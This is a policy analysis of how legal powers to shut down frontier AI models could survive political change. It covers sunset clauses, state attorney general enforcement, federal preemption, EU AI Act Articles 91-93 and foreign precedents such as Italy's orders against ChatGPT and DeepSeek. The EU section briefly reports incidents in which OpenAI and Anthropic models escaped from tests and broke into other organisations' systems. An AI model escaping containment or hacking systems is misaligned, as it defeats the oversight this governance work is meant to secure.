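Accounts differ on what the sunset in the June draft covers. Lori Trahan's office mentions a three-year limit only for the section that displaces state laws on AI development. But Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the transparency and audit duties would also expire after three years. The office's summary lists no shutdown power, so the draft offers no direct example of a sunset on such a power. Neither of the July bills has a sunset.

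The United States has already lost one shutdown power because the programme it belonged to expired. Under a 2006 law, the Department of Homeland Security inspected chemical facilities that terrorists might attack or steal from. A 2014 law let the Secretary order a plant to stop operating at once, without notice or a hearing, if there was an imminent threat of death or serious injury. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but one senator, Rand Paul, objected to passing the extension quickly, and the Senate left for its summer break. The programme lapsed on 28 July. CISA, which ran it, could no longer require anything of about 3,200 high-risk facilities, and more than two years later Congress had not restored the power.

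Almost nobody had voted against the law. It lapsed because Senate time is scarce and the problem did not seem urgent that week. A shutdown power that nobody had used for three years could easily lapse the same way.

A law can survive its sunset clause. Congress has repeatedly renewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad, and has used the deadlines to add restrictions. The intelligence agencies press hard for each renewal because they use the power every day. But if an administration disliked AI regulation, its agencies might not ask Congress to renew a shutdown power. A law enacted in mid-2027 with a three-year limit would need renewal by mid-2030, about 18 months after a new president took office.

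If drafters have to accept a sunset clause to win votes, the shutdown power should expire together with something developers want to keep, most obviously the clause displacing state laws. Companies that wanted a single national rule would then have to lobby to renew the shutdown power too. A regular review without automatic expiry would be safer still. The law could require the Government Accountability Office to report every three years on how officials had used the power, and guarantee a vote in each chamber on any changes the office recommended.

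### Should the power be hard to undo?

In *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that legislatures should be able to bind their successors and that the rule against it has no good basis in the Constitution. They argued that legislatures already commit later ones by borrowing money or building dams, which nobody considers illegitimate, and that binding promises would let a legislature achieve things it can't while it remains free to change its mind. John Roberts (a law professor, not the Chief Justice) and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in 2003 that entrenchment would let a temporary majority keep governing after voters had rejected it. Courts have not adopted Posner and Vermeule's view, so it is useful to drafters for its reasoning about promises.

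That reasoning fits AI fairly well. Developers plan data centres and training runs years ahead. If a company expects the shutdown power to last, it will find it cheaper to design its systems from the start so that it can stop them safely, but it has little reason to do so if it expects the power to disappear in 2029. The risk may also grow slowly, so if a president weakens the law, any disaster may happen under a successor.

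Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs, in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015), pointed out that formal rules are only one way to make a policy last. A policy can also last because it changes who has political power or what people want to keep. No special rule protected the Affordable Care Act as a whole from repeal, but by 2017 about 20 million people had gained insurance through it. A Republican Senate failed to repeal even part of it, by 49 votes to 51.

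A shutdown power could create some defenders, though it will not create 20 million beneficiaries. The verifiers would earn their living from the FRONTIER Act, and developers that had already paid to comply might not want new rivals to avoid the cost. Both groups would be self-interested, and verifiers in particular might defend rules that had stopped being useful. But their support would still be more reliable than general public concern, which can fade within months of an incident.

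Terry Moe was more pessimistic about what such efforts do to an agency. In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), he argued that the groups in power expect to lose it, so they protect their agency with detailed rules and deadlines that later opponents cannot easily change, but that also constrain the agency's supporters. Opponents whose votes are necessary demand procedures that slow the agency down. One of his examples was the Consumer Product Safety Commission. On this view, an agency can be clumsy because both sides, for different reasons, designed it to be. Anyone negotiating for the votes of four Republican senators should expect the same pressure, and should check whether an official could still complete each added procedure during an emergency.

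The best argument against a durable law is that Congress may have got it wrong. In 1958 it banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Chemists later learned to detect traces far too small to matter, but Congress did not exempt pesticide residues from the rule until 1996. The numbers in an AI law written in 2027 will probably go out of date much faster, and an amendment to correct them would need the same 60 Senate votes as a repeal.

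A shutdown power that survives political change would also be available to a president who abuses it. If a president used shutdown orders to punish critics, he could veto a bill to take the power away, as Gorsuch warned in *Slaughter*. Congress cannot reserve a simpler way to cancel those orders, because *INS v. Chadha* (1983) requires it to pass a law to overturn an executive decision.

These objections are mostly about particular numbers and orders, while the case for durability is mostly about the authority and the staff, so a drafter can treat them differently. The authority, the testing office and its income could be permanent, with thresholds that officials can adjust within limits. The law could also make orders expire after a year unless Congress passes another law extending them. This would be constitutional, and it would stop a president from keeping a critic's model offline for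 a whole term. However, a Congress friendly to the industry could let an order against a dangerous model lapse by doing nothing, so the year should start only after a court has had time to review the evidence.

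## State laws as a second source of authority

On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles immediately suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Three weeks earlier, one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. The order applied only in California, but within two days Cruise had stopped running its driverless cars nationwide. The White House played no part in the decision and could not have fired the officials who made it.

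States do not have this kind of permit system for frontier models. The California and New York legislatures each passed a bill that would have let a court stop a model, but both states ended up with laws based on disclosure and fines. If a new administration stopped using a federal shutdown power, those laws and some older business conduct laws would be the main alternative, unless Congress had preempted them.

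### Why a new president matters less in the states

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, including California, New York and Illinois, usually separately from the governor. An attorney general can generally sue without the governor's permission, in a state court where the President does not appoint the judges. A company usually cannot move the case to federal court just because it plans to argue that federal law overrides the state's.

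State offices also change parties. In November 2026, Democrats won attorney general offices from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues. But a single unwilling Secretary can leave a federal power unused, while a power held by several states goes unused only if all of them decline to act. In practice, California matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters there, but its officials also have the most to lose economically from a shutdown.

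### What the state laws allow

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, came closest to a shutdown law. Before training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down fully and promptly. Cloud companies would have needed a similar ability for customers training such models. The bill would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, but the Attorney General could have asked a judge for an injunction, a court order to stop.

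Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. It does not require models to be safe or to have an off switch. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law's penalty section does not mention injunctions.

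California's older Unfair Competition Law may help, because it lets the Attorney General ask a judge to stop unlawful business practices, including those that violate other laws. If a developer released a model without the safeguards its framework required for release, the Attorney General could ask a judge to enforce the framework. This use of SB 53 is untested, and a developer could avoid the risk by writing a vaguer framework.

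New York's RAISE Act was much stronger when legislators passed it in June 2025. That version barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

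Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace most of the text with rules modelled on California's SB 53. The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban on deploying dangerous models and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's Attorney General can still use an older law to ask a court to stop a business's "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts", as the office did in its 2022 lawsuit against Donald Trump's company. Under that law, a court could perhaps stop a developer that kept breaking the RAISE Act's rules, but deploying a dangerous model would not by itself break them.

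Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes it as similar to the California and New York laws, but the only one of the three that requires third-party audits. An audit could show the state that a developer was ignoring its own safety plan, which officials would struggle to discover by themselves, but it would not stop the model. The power to do that might come from an injunction provision in the law's enforcement section or, if it has none, from the state's general consumer-fraud law.

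State officials have also used charity law. Because a nonprofit controls OpenAI, the company needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its 2025 restructuring. Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that the nonprofit's safety committee could halt the release of a model. But the committee makes that decision rather than the state, and the commitment covers only OpenAI.

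### Pressure from Washington

A federal statute can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which had a similar aim to the moratorium. The order told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). It also created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge such laws in court, and made states with onerous laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

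An executive order cannot cancel a state law, and by late November 2026 no court had accepted the administration's arguments for overriding one. But states have sometimes backed down without a ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced it before a judge had decided either case. EPIC, a privacy group, complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

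States may not reliably resist an administration that is unwilling to regulate frontier developers, because it can put pressure on them. In Utah, the White House did so without a lawsuit. A bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, would have required frontier developers to produce safety plans and incident reports, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

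A developer can also argue that one state is regulating the whole country's commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not burden it too heavily. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reported that the White House's March 2026 framework for legislation calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon". But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. California could therefore probably stop a developer from offering a dangerous model to Californians, but an order to halt a training run in Texas would be much harder to defend.

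### A ceiling or a floor

Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption of state laws in a bipartisan bill before Lori Trahan agreed, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. Their June 2026 draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it turned the existing floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). On 16 June, 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to remove the preemption provision (Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026)).

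Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act is narrower but has no end date. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, protect children, and regulate the businesses and people who use AI. For example, a state could forbid its hospitals to use a model, as long as the law put no duties on the developer.

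The ban probably covers laws already in force, such as SB 53, because it applies to enforcing laws as well as adopting them. The July summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. A state might still argue that the word "new" protects existing laws. The ban would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. During that year, California probably could not enforce its own framework requirement, and there would be no federal one to replace it.

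On 19 November 2026 Trahan proposed a "federal floor" instead. It would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override weaker ones. The table shows what would remain under each approach if federal officials stopped enforcing the law.

| Federal law | State frontier laws | What states could still do |
|---|---|---|
| No preemption clause | Remain in force | Enforce them, and try to pass a state shutdown law |
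| Section 9 as introduced | Displaced on transparency, audits and incidents | Use general laws, restrict local users, and sue over the federal duties if they have opted in |
| Trahan's floor | Remain where they are more protective | All of this, plus enforce the stronger state laws |

The floor might preserve less state law than its supporters expect. The FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California's SB 53 gives them 15 days. If judges compared the laws one duty at a time, the federal rule would preempt California's because California's deadline is longer, even if nobody was enforcing the federal rule. Congress could prevent this by also preserving state duties that match the federal ones, and by suspending preemption whenever the Under Secretary's office misses a deadline or has no head.

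Neither approach clearly settles whether a state could pass its own shutdown law. Section 9 does not list orders to stop a model, but it appears to cover a requirement that developers get outside approval before release. The clause making section 8 the only route for emergency orders binds only federal officials, but a developer would still argue that a state order interfered with the system Congress chose.

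*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) would help the developer. Massachusetts had restricted its purchases from companies that did business in Burma, and the Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down because Congress had given the President flexible control over sanctions there. If a Commerce Secretary decided not to stop a model, the developer could similarly argue that Congress had left that choice to the Secretary. Drafters who want the states as a backup should therefore expressly preserve state shutdown powers.

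The floor could also lose the bill Republican votes it needs in the Senate. Obernolte had not agreed to it by the end of November. But Ted Lieu has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling, Broadband Breakfast reported.

### The case against state shutdown powers

Different states could give a company conflicting orders. After a jailbreak, California might accept a new filter on the model's answers while New York required retraining, and a company serving both would have to follow the stricter order or maintain two versions. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warned at a panel on 1 December that differing state rules could drive some services out of a state (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but most of them have nothing to do with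 shutting down a model.

States' lack of expertise is a more serious limitation. A state attorney general has lawyers and investigators, but generally has no laboratory for testing frontier models and only limited access to classified intelligence. In June, even the federal government and Anthropic could not agree on what one jailbreak meant. Fiefia wants states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, but accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

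One state could also decide for the whole country, as California effectively did with Cruise. A company might find it easier to withdraw a model nationally than to keep it out of one state, and voters in other states would have no say over the official responsible. Giving more officials this power also increases the chance that one of them misuses it. If each of 50 attorneys general had a 1% chance of obtaining an unjustified order in a given year, and their decisions were independent, the chance of at least one such order would be about 40%. An attorney general running for governor may be tempted to target a famous AI company.

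### One federal standard, enforced by the states

Congress could avoid many of these problems by letting state attorneys general enforce a single federal standard, as they already do in antitrust law. In 1988 California sued to undo a supermarket merger the day after the Federal Trade Commission gave final approval to a settlement allowing it. In *California v. American Stores* (1990), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a state could ask a court to break up the merged company under federal law, even though the federal regulator was satisfied. It is harder for a state to win such a case than to bring it. In 2020 a judge ruled against a group of states that had tried to block the merger of T-Mobile and Sprint, which federal regulators had accepted.

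The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, already gives states part of this role. Large developers would have to comply with their own safety frameworks, and a state attorney general who has opted in could seek an injunction to enforce this. A judge could therefore stop a release that a company's framework forbids. The bill would also bar a large developer from running a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, so a state might get a company's models switched off until it filed the statement and paid the fee.

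But these attorneys general could not ask for a shutdown on the ground that a model was dangerous, or enforce one that the Commerce Secretary had already ordered. Congress could let them do both, in the Washington court that already reviews section 8 orders. Having one court and one definition of imminent catastrophic risk would make conflicting orders much less likely. The court could appoint its own technical experts. Congress would also have to put the opt-in procedure in the statute, so that it does not depend on the Under Secretary.

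A developer would probably challenge this arrangement under *Printz v. United States* (1997), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make local sheriffs carry out background checks on gun buyers. That holding does not apply to states that volunteer. However, the Court also objected that the sheriffs would be executing federal law outside the President's control, and *Trump v. Slaughter* strengthens that objection. The long history of state antitrust suits is a good answer to it, but those suits mostly concern harm to a state's own residents as consumers, so it is unclear whether the answer would cover an application to shut down a model everywhere.

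A court should have to approve any order that states request, to limit what an ambitious attorney general can do alone. Congress could also require applications to come from at least three state attorneys general, including one from each major party. That would make a partisan campaign against one company harder, and the President could not defeat the rule by firing officials. But the rule could block a necessary order if every attorney general from one party refused to join, so in the most urgent cases a single state should be able to request an order lasting a few days.

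## Shutdown powers in the European Union and other countries

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to restrict frontier models or have them withdrawn from the EU market. A US president who declined to use a US shutdown power could not stop the Commission from using its own. However, the Commission cannot make an American company switch a model off in the United States.

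### How the Commission can act against a model

The AI Act, a 2024 EU law, regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The heaviest duties apply to companies whose models have "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Companies that offer such models in the EU must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises them.

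Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to hand over documents and information by a set date. If that is not enough, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model under *Article 92* after consulting a board of national representatives. An alert from the Act's scientific panel can prompt such a test. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the testers ask for the model's weights and for as much access as the company's own staff have. They can also make the company turn off any logging that would show what they were testing.

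The shutdown power is in Article 93, under which the Commission may request that a company restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". The text does not require that harm has occurred or that the model has been evaluated first, so the trigger is looser than in either US bill. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may negotiate with the company, and the Commission can make the company's promises legally binding.

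*Article 101* lets the Commission enforce a request by fining a company that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $65 billion, the maximum would be $1.95 billion. Daily fines under the AI Kill Switch Act would take 98 days to reach that amount, but their total would keep growing, while the European fine is capped unless the Commission brings a new case. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties in its rules for setting the amount, but it authorises only fines.

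Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. That would be too slow in an emergency, so the July regulation added a faster route. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs to find only that, at first sight, the company has broken the Act. This power took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

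The interim power has weaknesses that a US drafter should avoid. The Commission created it in a procedural regulation, under articles of the Act that authorise detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, so a company could argue that the Commission gave itself a power the legislature never granted. The penalty for defying an interim order is unclear, because Article 101 lists Article 93 requests but does not mention interim measures. The regulation sets no end date for an order. It also requires an apparent violation, so the Commission might struggle to stop a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule.

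Article 93's strongest measure applies to models supplied to the market. The Commission would find it harder to act against a training run or a model that only the developer's staff use, although it could perhaps request changes to either to reduce a systemic risk.

*Recital 169*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, confirms that a company can challenge any of the Commission's decisions in the EU courts. Judges can change the amount of a fine, including by raising it. A decision normally stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

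### What the Commission has done so far

Developers of the most advanced models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It first used its new powers on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked some leading developers about security, outside testing and monitoring of models after release, and more than 30 other companies about copyright and training data.

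In October and November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the summer's incidents, in which their models had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that both companies had told officials about the incidents before making them public. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said her staff still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reported that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November.

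On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. In its first four months with these powers, the Commission had not restricted a model or fined a developer. The US Commerce Department took three days to act in June, on a much shakier legal basis. The comparison is a little unfair to the Commission, because the breaches ended before its powers began and there was no running system to stop.

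The Commission may also have trouble showing that the Act applies, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). The Act also requires companies with systemic-risk models to address risks from developing them, which supports the Commission's case.

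### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the AI Act just before the Commission's powers took effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software for screening job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission's edition of the Act, which marks amended passages, shows no changes to Articles 91 to 93 or 101.

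The amending law made the AI Office the only regulator for most AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can inspect premises in the EU, have a system withdrawn or recalled, and impose periodic penalties. Removing a chatbot would often have nearly the same effect on the public as removing the model.

National regulators can ask the AI Office to act against one of these systems. The office then has four months to announce that it will act or explain why it won't. The FRONTIER Act has no such rule for verifiers' referrals, but a four-month deadline would be useless in an emergency.

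### How long the European power might last

Only the Commission can propose a change to the Act. The European Parliament then has to approve it, along with at least 15 of the 27 national governments, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A new government in one country therefore can't repeal the power on its own.

But the EU can move quickly when its institutions agree. The European Commission proposed the amending law in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), dated 19 November 2025. Parliament and the governments adopted the final text less than eight months later, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. That was six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The institutions could have used the same law to weaken the powers over general-purpose models, but they chose not to.

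The Commission's five-year term also helps. Ursula von der Leyen's Commission is due to serve until late 2029, most of a year after the US presidential inauguration in January. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, though it has never done so. Individual commissioners are much less secure, because the Commission's president can require any of them to resign.

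The AI Office is not independent of the Commission. The Act defines it as a function of the Commission, which created it by its own decision in January 2024. The office belongs to the department for digital policy, which also promotes the European AI industry, so it has much the same conflict of interest as the US Commerce Department. The amending law entitles the office to "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the yearly budget determines the amount.

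Article 93 uses the word "may", so the Commission can decline to act, as a US Secretary could. Where the Commission has a duty to act, EU law makes inaction easier to challenge, because Parliament or any member state can sue without showing an injury. Sweden sued after the Commission missed a December 2013 deadline for criteria to identify hormone-disrupting chemicals. It won in December 2015, but the criteria did not apply until 2018.

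A later Commission could also fine a company for violations that an earlier one ignored. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each formal step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. If the current Commission dropped the OpenAI case, its successor could probably still reopen it.

Some national governments want lighter rules. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called in June 2025 for a pause in applying the AI Act, and the delay to the high-risk rules shows that such pressure can succeed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that civil society groups, by contrast, were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

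US pressure is harder to resist because it can affect both trade and individuals. In September 2025 the EU's trade commissioner reportedly held up a €2.95 billion fine on Google for several days because of tariff talks. The Commission then imposed it, and President Trump threatened retaliation. That December, the US State Department imposed an entry ban on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms. An official deciding whether to withdraw an American model will know about both episodes. The Commission can still act under this pressure, as it did with Google, though perhaps late.

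### Commission v Hungary

EU law protects some national regulators far better than it protects the AI Office. In September 2008, András Jóri became Hungary's data protection supervisor for a six-year term. At the end of 2011, Viktor Orbán's government replaced his office with a new authority and appointed someone else to lead it. The government argued that it was reorganising the system, as every state is entitled to do.

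An EU directive required data protection authorities to act with "complete independence". In *Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12), decided in April 2014, the EU's Court of Justice held that Hungary had broken that rule by ending Jóri's term early. The Court said Hungary could change its system, but had to let him finish his term or leave under rules already in law. Otherwise, it reasoned, regulators might do what they thought politicians wanted in order to keep their jobs.

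The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1935 but abandoned it in *Trump v. Slaughter*. American judges ask whether voters can hold the President responsible for what a regulator does, while the European judges asked whether a regulator could decide cases without fear of the government. Jóri's case also involved an EU directive, which Hungary's parliament could not cancel. In the United States, no legislature stands above Congress, and the Court now reads the Constitution as favouring the President.

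European data protection regulators now have stronger formal protection against dismissal. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a state can dismiss a member of its authority only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. The EU treaties require independent control of data protection, so an ordinary law could not abolish it. But in Europe too, a regulator can win in court too late to return to office. The judgment in Jóri's case did not reinstate him, and his original term ended five months later.

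This protection does not cover the AI Office. The Court has applied similar reasoning to other regulators, including Spanish telecoms officials who lost their posts when agencies merged, but it relied on EU telecoms law. The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently but has no comparable rule on dismissal. A future EU law could create a separate AI agency whose head had such protection.

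### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Parliament elects the four members of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, for a single seven-year term. On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect and without a prior hearing. It also objected that OpenAI had not shown a legal basis for training on personal data, did not properly inform people and did not check children's ages.

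OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy within about a day of the order. The order did not explicitly require this, but OpenAI could hardly run the service without processing its users' data. Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini called the order disproportionate but had no power to lift it.

On 11 April the Garante published a list of conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to that data being used in training, and ask users their age. OpenAI met enough of the conditions to restore the service on 28 April, four weeks after cutting it off. The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine, which OpenAI said it would appeal.

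The case resembles the American suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in its speed and length, and in both cases a narrower order led to a full shutdown. But the Garante published its reasons at the start and its conditions within two weeks, and its members did not depend on the government for their jobs. The published conditions are probably the most useful feature for an AI law to copy, because they gave OpenAI a clear way to get the order lifted.

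DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was less cooperative. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked what personal data its chatbot collected and where the company stored it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called this answer completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data at once.

By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people could still reach the chatbot through its website. DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, so the order could not affect other people's copies. The dispute was not settled quickly. The Garante's power had worked well on a company that wanted to stay in Europe, but it worked much less well on DeepSeek, which denied operating there.

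Privacy law is also a poor basis for stopping most catastrophic risks. The Garante could stop ChatGPT because the service handles personal data, but a model's ability to help design a biological weapon is not a privacy violation. To act on that danger, an independent regulator would have to find a data protection problem in the same product, much as US officials had to describe a jailbreak as an export problem.

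### The United Kingdom, China and South Korea

| Country | Who may suspend a service | Ground | What new leaders could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No official has a specific power over frontier models | General emergency, privacy and online-safety laws | A government with a majority could create or repeal a power within months |
| China | The cyberspace regulator and other ministries | Breaking the rules on generative AI and refusing to correct it, or a serious violation | Nearly everything, without a vote in the legislature |
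| South Korea | The Minister of Science and ICT | Breaking the AI Basic Act's duties | The minister, the detailed rules and how strictly to enforce them |

Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the UK's 2024 election, but Parliament has not passed any. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and cannot give them orders. The nearest thing to a ministerial shutdown power is in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. As introduced in November 2025, the bill would let a minister give national-security directions to certain operators, including large data centres, when their networks and information systems are threatened. A minister might use this power to disconnect a compromised system, but it is not designed for a model that is dangerous while working normally.

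In an extreme case, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the government make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. No government has used this power, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. A British shutdown law would be easier to pass and repeal than an American one, because a government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass or repeal a statute, and the House of Lords can usually only delay it by about a year.

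China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, let regulators order a company to correct a violation and suspend its service if it refuses or the case is serious. Regulators can also have foreign services blocked. The measures cover political content as well as safety, since a service may not generate material that undermines state power. They do not apply to research that a company never offers to the public in China.

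Chinese regulators can act quickly against a company, as they did with the ride-hailing company Didi. In July 2021, days after Didi listed its shares in New York, the cyberspace regulator stopped it from registering new users and had its app removed from Chinese app stores. The restrictions lasted until January 2023, by which time the leadership was again encouraging technology companies to grow. The regulator is also an office of the Communist Party, and a company has little prospect of defeating it in court, so neglect or a lawsuit will not end its power. Whether it uses that power for safety depends entirely on what the leadership wants.

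South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to assess and reduce risks, and the minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation. A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), a trivial amount for a frontier developer. The ministry said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. Because the minister's orders address violations, a dangerous model could stay online if its developer had met its duties.

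The law has already survived one change of power. The National Assembly passed it with votes from both main parties in December 2024, less than two weeks after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol, and it took effect under his successor and political opponent, Lee Jae-myung. South Korea's privacy regulator also kept working under the acting president. In February 2025, DeepSeek followed the regulator's recommendation to suspend new downloads of its app. Downloads resumed in late April, after the company changed its privacy policy.
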